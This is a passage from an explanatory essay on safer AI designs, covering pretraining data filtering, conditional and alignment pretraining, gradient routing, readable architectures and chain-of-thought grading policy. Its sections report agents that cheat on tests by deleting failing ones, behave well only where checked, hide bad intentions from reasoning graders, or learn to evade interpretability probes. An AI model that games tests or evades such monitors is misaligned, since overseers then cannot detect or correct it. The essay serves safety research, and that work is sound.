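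Changes to pretraining come closer to meeting the design condition. If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach the model that subject from the beginning instead of uncovering existing knowledge. The safety condition needs a small adjustment because the safer model is supposed to know less about one subject. The fair test is whether it is as capable as the standard model at everything else.

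### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The simplest method is to delete text about a dangerous subject before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small language model then reads the rest and rejects those that probably contain dangerous knowledge. For example, a news story about a hospital outbreak might fail the first check but should pass the second. Because so few documents reached the second stage, it used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the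 second stage and deleted every document the word list flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions by experts about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. They did not test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, while guessing among the four choices would get 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a second version that did not show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

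Safeguards added after training did about as well as filtering on these tests. Filtering had a clear advantage only when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the added safeguards could withstand. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the best of those safeguards, but it did not affect the filtered models. A determined group could train for longer, but O'Brien and colleagues think it would have more trouble collecting good material, because WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000.

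Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the summary of the relevant paper with each question. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool would not need the model, although a model might still help someone who couldn't understand the papers. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material, prevented the models from using the summaries. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the text.

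Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced a model's score on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to guessing, and preserved its useful abilities. For example, if an unfiltered model scored 55% on a test where guessing gives 25%, this reduction would lower its score to about 45%, which is still well above guessing. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI has used such a filter on an open-weight model.

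### What filtering costs as models grow

Filtering seems to remove knowledge more effectively from larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a few dangerous sentences could be removed from a textbook without discarding the rest. This preserved more useful ability for the same amount of removal, and the effect grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend for ordinary filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that a small model predicts specialist text mostly from its general grasp of language, which filtering doesn't remove, while a larger model also learns the specialist facts and so loses more when they are missing.

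The performance loss from filtering may also grow with computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters that remove low-quality text, and its results suggest that with enough computing power, using no filter works best. It didn't test the removal of dangerous text. But if companies have more computing power than text to use it on, discarding 8% of their documents is a loss, even if it doesn't show up in small models.

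A more accurate filter would discard less harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the hazardous-biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the text it is meant to remove, but that only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. They also worry about the dangerous text a filter misses, because larger models learn more from each example. They cite a finding that roughly the same number of malicious documents can change a model's behaviour, whatever the model's size. The comparison is rather loose, because somebody wrote those documents to plant a particular behaviour, and a model probably needs more than a few papers to learn a branch of virology.

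Some dangerous abilities are also part of useful ones. A model that learns enough general biology might work out what a filter removed from its training data, and a filter broad enough to prevent that would make the model useless to biologists. Programming is even harder to filter, since the skills that let a coding agent repair a payment page also help it break into one. Bengio and colleagues note that limiting such abilities conflicts with what companies want to sell. Filtering is most practical for subjects that few customers need and that are covered in few documents.

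### Marking bad text instead of deleting it

Filtering training data works less well on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic or harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that appear in only a few documents, whereas a model can insult someone or go along with a harmful request without special knowledge. They also suggest that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

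A method from 2023 lets a model learn from bad text without imitating it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and other researchers compared several ways of bringing human preferences into pretraining. They used three tasks: avoiding toxic language, keeping personal data private, and following a style guide for Python code. One of the methods, conditional training, has an automatic scorer rate each sentence or line of code. Training then puts a marker in front of it:

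"good" if the score is at least *t*, and "bad" otherwise

The researchers choose the threshold *t*. Suppose the training data include a forum where one person answers a question politely and another replies with an insult. The model learns to predict both replies, and it learns which marker goes with each. The developer then supplies the "good" marker when using the model, so the model continues with polite text. A filter with the same threshold would have deleted the insult from the training data.

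RLHF changes a model that has already learned to imitate both good and bad text, whereas conditional training teaches the model to distinguish them from the start. The method still depends on the scorer that assigns the markers. A scorer that checks only for toxicity would give the "good" marker to a polite sentence that gives false advice. Conditional training also had a capability penalty. Korbak conjectures in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) that part of the penalty came from the test, which used text written by GPT-3. That text had no markers, whereas the model had been trained on text with them.

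### How text about AI affects a model's behaviour

Training data also contain much writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to safety researchers' papers on deception. A model that acts as an AI assistant might learn from this writing how AI assistants behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled test of this idea, using models with 6.9 billion parameters.

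The researchers trained one model on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more models had the ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories. In one model's extra documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly. They then gave every model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values.

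The researchers wrote artificial documents about scenarios taken from articles, but none about a second set of scenarios taken from textbooks. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
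| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which fits the view that a model needs training data about bad behaviour to avoid it. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained hardly any descriptions of such decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether safety researchers' own papers make models worse, because the filter removed them along with the novels and everything else about AI.

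The benefit lasted through ordinary post-training. When the prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned it clearly.

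The good examples reduced the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The largest loss came from adding them throughout pretraining, which cut the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, but it may matter to a company that competes on such scores. The researchers could afford to train each model only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

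Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training was nearly as effective. After post-training, that model chose badly 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on the documents throughout. A company could therefore try the method on a model it already has, though a short extra stage at the end looks more like a correction than a new way of building a model.

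The safety evidence is weaker than the reported figures make it look. The models only chose between two written answers, and they were too weak to act as agents. A model trained on thousands of stories in which the AI makes the right choice may have learned which answer to expect in such questions. The textbook scenarios make this less likely, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The post-training left out reinforcement learning on final results, which can teach a model to cheat regardless of what it has read about AI. The method also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly more generally.

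Nobody knows how these effects change in much larger models. Tice and colleagues expect filtering to remain useful for some text about AI, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a chain of thought, which could help a model work out when somebody is reading its reasoning.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that controls where a model stores what it learns, whereas filters and added documents change the training data. The model is trained on all the data, but training steers dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the network, which the developer then deletes.

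After each piece of text, training calculates a gradient, which tells it how to change every parameter to predict that text better. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the rule is:

change in a parameter = −learning rate × mask × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each change. If every mask is 1, this is normal training. For a text about viruses, the developer sets the mask to 1 in the part reserved for virology and to 0 elsewhere, so only that part learns from the text.

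This method has an advantage over filtering because it can also work on text that nobody has labelled. The reserved part picks up related knowledge, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment, they confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its internal state. The same number came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. Their explanation is that once the reserved part can predict a kind of text, it also helps predict unlabelled text of that kind, which leaves fewer mistakes for the rest of the network to learn from.

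Absorption gives gradient routing an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests and trees. When some forest stories were unlabelled, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. They also routed just 20 terms related to virology in a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting the reserved part at first damaged the model's general abilities as much as its knowledge of virology. After a short repair and some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was 0.18 higher than before on virology texts and only 0.03 higher on ordinary ones.

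Shilov and colleagues reduced the damage with a version called selective gradient masking. Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved parameters. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text changes all the parameters, as in normal training.

They used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained with either of two filters. Attackers would also have needed about as much retraining to restore the biology as with the stricter filter, and seven times as much as with a leading unlearning method. The method required 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. Filtering required no extra computing power in this experiment, because the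 filtered models trained on other material instead of biology.

The researchers also measured how much knowledge from unlabelled data leaked into the rest of the network when they removed Spanish from a bilingual model. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. The model ended up as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the largest was far smaller than commercial models.

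Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to a behavioural tendency. They trained an agent to reach good squares on a small grid and avoid bad ones, but they could check which kind it had reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. Under ordinary training, it learned to avoid bad squares only where the researchers could check. With gradient routing, seeking good squares and seeking bad ones developed in separate parts of the network. When the researchers used only the part that sought good squares, the agent headed for them even without checks. Language models have no such neat division between good and bad goals, so this result is far from a solution to deception.

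### Several versions from one training run

Filtering becomes expensive when a developer wants several versions of a model, because each one needs its own training run. Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to produce them all at once. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The output of this part of a layer is:

core + *m*₁ × module 1 + *m*₂ × module 2 + …

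Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a developer can choose among 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Its five versions, one with every module off and four with a single module on, closely matched five models trained separately on filtered data, while requiring a fifth as much training. A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small adapter for each subject, did equally well. But its adapters interfered with each other when several were on, unlike GRAM's modules.

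GRAM did much better than filtering and the adapters when only half the data had labels. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of a standard model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. On the subjects the models weren't supposed to learn, where a lower score is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and the other two methods scored 0.85. The GRAM model still predicted text on those subjects as well as a standard model does after 60% of its training, though much of that ability may be general knowledge of language. The score doesn't measure whether the model would be useful to an attacker.

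The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the largest gave an odd result on the subject it was supposed to keep. They don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation. Anthropic, which supported the work, has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models or tested it at the scale of its largest ones. GRAM would also make training more complicated, and Roland and colleagues admit that developers may prefer to avoid this. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) takes up the same idea for mixture-of-experts models, which already have separate parts that a developer could remove and use only some of them for each token.

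### When defenders need the same knowledge

Vaccine researchers need to understand viruses, and security engineers need to know how people attack computers. A model that lacks this knowledge is safer if someone misuses it, but less useful to these researchers and engineers. Developers therefore have a reason to offer different versions to different users.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that a model refuse doubtful requests by default and that users prove who they are to unlock particular subjects. For example, a scientist might need a biosafety certificate to ask about the surface proteins of viruses. Such a system could work with any existing model, but the model would still have the knowledge, and an unverified user might trick it into answering.

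Filtered models can still use information in a prompt, and this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive material only when it serves trusted users. Their experiment shows that a model can answer simple questions from a paper's summary, but a research assistant may need to have learned the subject more thoroughly. GRAM would provide this deeper knowledge, because each module learns its subject during pretraining. The company would turn on the virology module for the vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

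These arrangements protect against different people. A thief who copied a GRAM model from the company's servers would get every module, while a thief who took only the filtered model would not get the database. A company that wanted to publish a GRAM model could delete the sensitive modules first. None of the arrangements would stop a verified scientist with bad intentions.

A separate module also gives a company a specific part of the network to monitor. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity there could reveal when a model is using a sensitive ability. In an ordinary network, researchers would first have to find where that ability is.

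## Interpretability research and the design of models

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, including which parts produce a particular ability. Safety researchers hope it will let people check a model's reasons instead of relying on its behavior. Engineers might also use the findings to build more capable models, so interpretability could lead to safer designs, or it could mostly increase capabilities as a side effect.

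### Circuits that continue a pattern

A transformer looks back at earlier text through components called attention heads. Researchers at Anthropic found that some of these, which they named induction heads, continue repeated patterns. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current token occurred and makes whatever followed it more likely:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely, then "on", and so on. This works even for sequences that weren't in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

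Researchers later tested this by switching off the induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), doing so reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences, and made a model with 3 billion much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads may matter less for ordinary text, where a model can rely on more than repetition.

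### How induction heads influenced new architectures

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

new state = A × old state + B × current token

output = C × new state + D × current token

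A state space model learns the matrices A, B, C and D in training. Its computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models still predicted language less well than transformers. It was unclear whether attention was better in itself or had just received more funding and more suitable chips.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two tiny tasks. In one, based on induction heads, a model reads 30 symbols and must recall the symbol that followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". Attention solved both tasks, but existing state space models did not. The researchers concluded that these models could not reliably remember what followed a particular event or compare distant tokens.

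They designed a layer called H3 to do both by linking two state space models and multiplying signals between them. In the example, the first model stores the previous token. When the 2 arrives, a multiplication passes it to the second model because the token before it was "a", and the second model stores it. When "a" appears again, another multiplication outputs the stored 2.

The table gives the results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

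| Kind of layer | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Without attention layers, H3 came much closer to the transformer's perplexity than the older designs did. But the tasks were an imperfect guide to performance on real text, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks and still had the lower perplexity. With two attention layers added, the older design reached a perplexity of 19.8, already better than the transformer, and H3 improved on it by only 0.2.

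Two more architectures followed in 2023. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used a larger set of recall tasks to identify what attention does well. They describe these tasks as grounded in interpretability research. Their design, Hyena, matched a transformer's perplexity at 335 million parameters with 20% less computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its layers ran 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention.

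Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used an induction-head task and selective copying, a task in which a model has to remember some tokens and ignore the rest. Suppose a model reads a log of 10,000 card payments and needs to remember only the one that failed. Older state space models update their state by the same rule at every entry, so they can't keep or ignore an entry based on its content. Mamba makes B, C and the size of each update depend on the current token, so the model can store the failed payment and ignore the others. Gu and Dao report that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched transformers twice its size, and that Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

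Designers continued to use small recall tasks. *Zoology* (2023) measures recall in efficient language models, and *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) uses a collection of such tasks to choose between designs that combine different kinds of layers.

### How much interpretability contributed

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real example of a danger that its author had considered mostly theoretical. Some safety researchers replied that interpretability had not made any leading model more accurate, and that none of the earlier advances credited to it had survived as models grew. They said the same had happened to most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks. These replies concerned H3 and Hyena. Mamba is harder to reconcile with their argument because its reported gains were larger and persisted in models with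 up to 3 billion parameters.

Even so, the architects took little from interpretability beyond a small test and a reason to believe that passing it mattered for language. Much of the rest came from elsewhere. Gu and Dao adapted selective copying from a task published in 2016, and they connect their selection mechanism with the gates in older recurrent networks. Fu and colleagues say that an earlier technique, linear attention, inspired the form of H3, and associative recall was already a known test of memory. The architects could also use these tests without understanding the inside of any network. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) notes that earlier comparisons of architectures on such tasks had not used causal interventions, in which researchers change something inside a network and watch the effect on its output.

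The induction-head research therefore probably led to these architectures slightly sooner, and something like them would have appeared without it. Their designers wanted speed and quality, and did not present them as safer than transformers. The architectures meet the design condition, but without evidence that they are safer, they count as a capability externality of interpretability, though perhaps a small one.

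The case also started an argument about what to publish. Those who worry about helping capabilities research point out that it is easier than alignment and employs more people, so a finding that helps both will mostly serve capabilities. They would rather have interpretability researchers study narrow questions, such as how a model represents its values, than try to explain networks in general. One reply is that capabilities research already has many workable ideas and gains little from one more, whereas alignment has few and might gain a lot. Narrow research may also miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* concludes that there is no general answer for work that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks.

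### Giving each feature its own neuron

Interpretability researchers have also tried to design networks that people can understand. The main obstacle is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) mentions a neuron that responds to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons. This causes some interference, but only rarely, because most features are absent most of the time. If this is right, removing the overlap should make the network perform worse.

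Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tried to reduce the overlap by changing the function that a layer applies to its neurons' values:

new values = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of values, and softmax turns it into shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. Across four neurons, the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 stay almost the same, while the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 each shrink to a quarter. A feature spread over four neurons therefore becomes much weaker than one held by a single neuron, so training favors giving each feature its own neuron.

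The change made neurons easier to understand. In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. But a model with only this change performed like an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models.

Elhage and colleagues removed the loss by adding a step that rescales the values afterwards. But rescaling can also make faint, spread-out features strong again. They found evidence that the model still used such features, which had become harder to find because their values were so small before the rescaling. They still considered the result a net gain because people could understand more neurons than before.

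Later research has weakened the case for changing the neurons. For years, researchers studied ordinary models with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a few recognisable features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a computation in an ordinary language model about as compactly with its neurons as with those features. If standard models are easier to read, developers gain less from adopting a design meant to be readable.

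### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a more drastic change, training transformers with very few connections. A weight sets the strength of a connection between two parts of a network, and an ordinary transformer uses almost all of its weights. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, usually gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

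The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task while everything else stayed fixed at its average value. When a sparse model and an ordinary model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The sparse models also did badly on a task when the researchers disabled only the circuit for that task.

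The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also predicted a failure from a circuit. One model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text to decide how many brackets should close a list. They reasoned that a very long list would weaken the average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the most useful result for safety, because understanding a readable model exposed a fault in models that nobody had managed to read. But each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of work, and closing a bracket is far simpler than repairing a payment page.

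A later study supports the claim about readability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable ordinary model. Even at the lower figure, a $10 million training run would cost $1 billion, and every answer would cost 100 times as much. Hardly any developer could expect to gain enough from safety to satisfy the adoption inequality at that price.

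Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but AI chips are poorly suited to them. The fastest parts of a chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to form such blocks. On an H100, a common AI chip, these parts perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think that even specially designed chips could not close the gap, because allowing arbitrary connections takes extra space on the chip. They therefore think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. They also found it hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

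They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early test, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal numbers and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of quotation mark. A developer might one day use this method to examine how a commercial model handles deception, while keeping that model's standard design.

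### Switching off whole neurons

Sparse models need less compute if they leave out whole neurons instead of individual weights. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaces some of a transformer's layers with a very large pool of simple neurons. For each token, a small network selects a few of them, and the layer adds up their outputs. In the largest models, each token uses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the parameters in these layers. Mixture-of-experts models work similarly but select large blocks of neurons.

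The neurons only multiply and add, so once the selection is known, people can use ordinary algebra to analyse what a layer does. Giving the neurons one of the usual nonlinear functions made the models predict text less well, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. With equal computing power, Schug's models predicted text at least as well as models with four other kinds of layer, at sizes of up to 4 billion parameters.

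The design may therefore have a negative alignment tax, but the evidence that people can interpret it is much weaker. Schug examined a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The model tended to use similar sets of neurons for similar words. For example, names grouped together near pronouns, and the neurons selected for "dog" resembled those for other animals. For "wore", however, the closest matches had no apparent connection with the word. Even when the matches make sense, they explain little about why a model chose an answer.

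### Building models around named concepts

Concept-based models have labels that people understand built into the network. In the strictest version, a concept bottleneck, the model estimates how strongly each concept on a list applies, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. A model that answers a shop's customers might estimate how strongly "refund", "complaint" and "failed payment" apply to a message before writing a reply. Anyone can then see which concepts led to the answer.

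A model restricted to a list of named concepts loses any information that isn't on the list. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of readable designs, describes hybrids that recover some of the lost accuracy by adding a second path without labels. In some of them, this path is trained to contain no information about the named concepts, so that the model can't bypass the labels. People still can't read what passes through the second path.

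Guide Labs has built a concept-based language model with 8 billion parameters. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace each token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. The company also reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much text, which is encouraging but vague.

A later paper from the company, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), gives more useful evidence about cost, from experiments over a thousandfold range of computing power with models that write from left to right and a type of diffusion model. The readable structure caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with scale. As an illustration, if the loss amounted to 10% more computing power, a developer would pay an extra $1 million on a $10 million training run and $100 million on a $1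 billion run. If the loss grew with scale, as it did for softmax linear units without rescaling, the extra cost of the larger run could be several times higher.

By the paper's own measures, the models also became easier to understand as they became more capable. But the paper tested only one of many possible designs, and the models' training stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Commercial models go through much more reinforcement learning, which might change how a model uses its concepts.

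### Using interpretability to guide training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes reinforcement learning on concepts as a next step. A developer could reward a model for both what it writes and the concepts it uses to decide. For example, a coding agent might lose reward if a concept such as "make the test pass without fixing the fault" was active while it edited a file. Unlike RLHF, this could penalise a bad motive that leaves no sign in the finished reply.

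The objection is that a model trained to satisfy an interpretability tool may learn to evade it. Suppose a probe detects cheating from a certain pattern in an agent's activations. If training penalises the pattern, the agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by representing the same plan in a way the probe misses. Training rewards both equally, but in the second case the agent still cheats and the developer has lost the means of detecting it. Korbak and colleagues raised the same concern about training on the chain of thought, and some safety researchers call this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique".

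A forum post about Guide Labs' model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, makes this objection to the model itself. Its training appears to push internal features towards labelled concepts, so the model might learn to display the right labels while something else determines its decisions. This worry is reasonable because models with softmax linear units seem to have kept using features in a form that was hard to see, even though nobody trained them to deceive a detector.

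One reply is to test whether the concepts affect the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how a user can edit a concept and check the immediate effect on the model's next-token scores. This can show that a concept affects the output, but not that it was the main reason for a decision. Gao and colleagues used a stricter test. They held everything outside a circuit fixed and checked that the behaviour remained. The case for concept-based models would be stronger if they passed a similar test on decisions that matter for safety.

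A developer can also keep a second tool out of training and use it only to check the result. If the probe used in training detects less cheating but the second tool does not, the model has probably learned to evade the probe. This check works only while the second tool stays independent of training, and a developer who keeps adjusting the training until neither tool detects cheating is indirectly training against both.

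The safest option is to use interpretability without rewarding a model for how its internals look. Gradient routing, for example, relies on labels for the training text, so the model isn't trained against a detector. Researchers could also use a probe to find the training examples that cause a fault and then correct those examples. This puts less optimisation pressure on the probe than a direct reward does, though repeated corrections could still favour faults that the probe can't detect.

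Guide Labs offers another way to avoid such training, by strengthening or suppressing concepts while the model runs. The company claims that this can replace thousands of examples used in safety training. Corrections would take fewer resources, but anyone who controls the model could reverse them. This safeguard also depends on designing the model so that people can read its concepts.

### What readability costs

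The alignment tax of a readable model ranges from a possible gain in performance to a thousandfold increase in computing cost.

| Design | Reported cost | Evidence that people can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units, without rescaling | Performs like a model 30–50% smaller | Neurons seemed much easier to understand in early tests |
| Softmax linear units, with rescaling | Little or none | Clear explanations for 60% of neurons instead of 35%, but some features may be hidden |
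| Weight-sparse transformers | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Circuits about 16 times smaller on simple programming tasks |
| Sparsely gated linear neurons | None; predicted text as well or better | Similar words use similar neurons in a very small model |
| Concept-based language models | A small loss that did not grow with scale | Labelled concepts that users can edit, but uncertain how fully they explain decisions |

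The design that requires the most resources has the best evidence of readability, and those that require the least have weaker evidence. The superposition hypothesis would partly explain this pattern. If networks perform well because they pack many features into few neurons, a readable network has to give up that advantage or make up for it in another way. Schug's models may make up for it by having many more neurons and using few of them at a time. Softmax linear units with rescaling seem to have kept some of the packing in a form that is harder to see.

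Concept-based models currently look like the best compromise, because the penalty for using them is small enough for a company to consider and researchers have measured it over a wide range of scales. However, a person may read the labels correctly and still misunderstand the model.

Readability meets the safety condition only if it helps people find or prevent dangerous behaviour. To test this directly, researchers could give two teams equally capable coding agents with the same hidden fault, such as deleting tests when nobody is watching. The first team's agent would have a readable design. The second team's would have a standard design, and that team could use the best available tools for studying ordinary networks. If the first team found the fault more often or much faster, a developer could compare that benefit with the extra cost of the design.

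## What AI developers have adopted and what they have dropped

Companies have used a few safer designs in the models they release, and have given some of their reasons in system cards and public statements. The best documented is a training rule under which a model reasons in text but earns no reward for what the text contains. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted this rule, and both have broken it by accident. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor than before, although the company seems to have followed the rule while training it.

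### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses programs and language models called graders to score each attempt. Its policy is that graders should not score the chain of thought. A grader can lower a coding agent's reward because the agent deleted a failing test, but not because the agent wrote that it was going to. OpenAI bases the policy on its own experiments, which showed that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable can learn to leave out its bad intentions and still misbehave. This is unusually direct evidence for the adoption condition, because a company cites a research result as its reason for training models this way.

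The research also addressed a practical problem. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that agents found more complex ways to cheat as reinforcement learning grew, and that the only general remedy so far was for people to check for it by hand. A readable chain of thought lets another model do much of the checking. An agent that cheats on its tests is a bad product, so engineers would want this monitoring whatever they thought about long-term risks.

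In return, OpenAI gives up a source of reward, because a company that leaves the reasoning ungraded can't correct that reasoning directly during training.

Anthropic (2025) described the same practice in December, when it added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which warned about rewarding reasoning directly, but their co-authorship does not commit the company to a rule.

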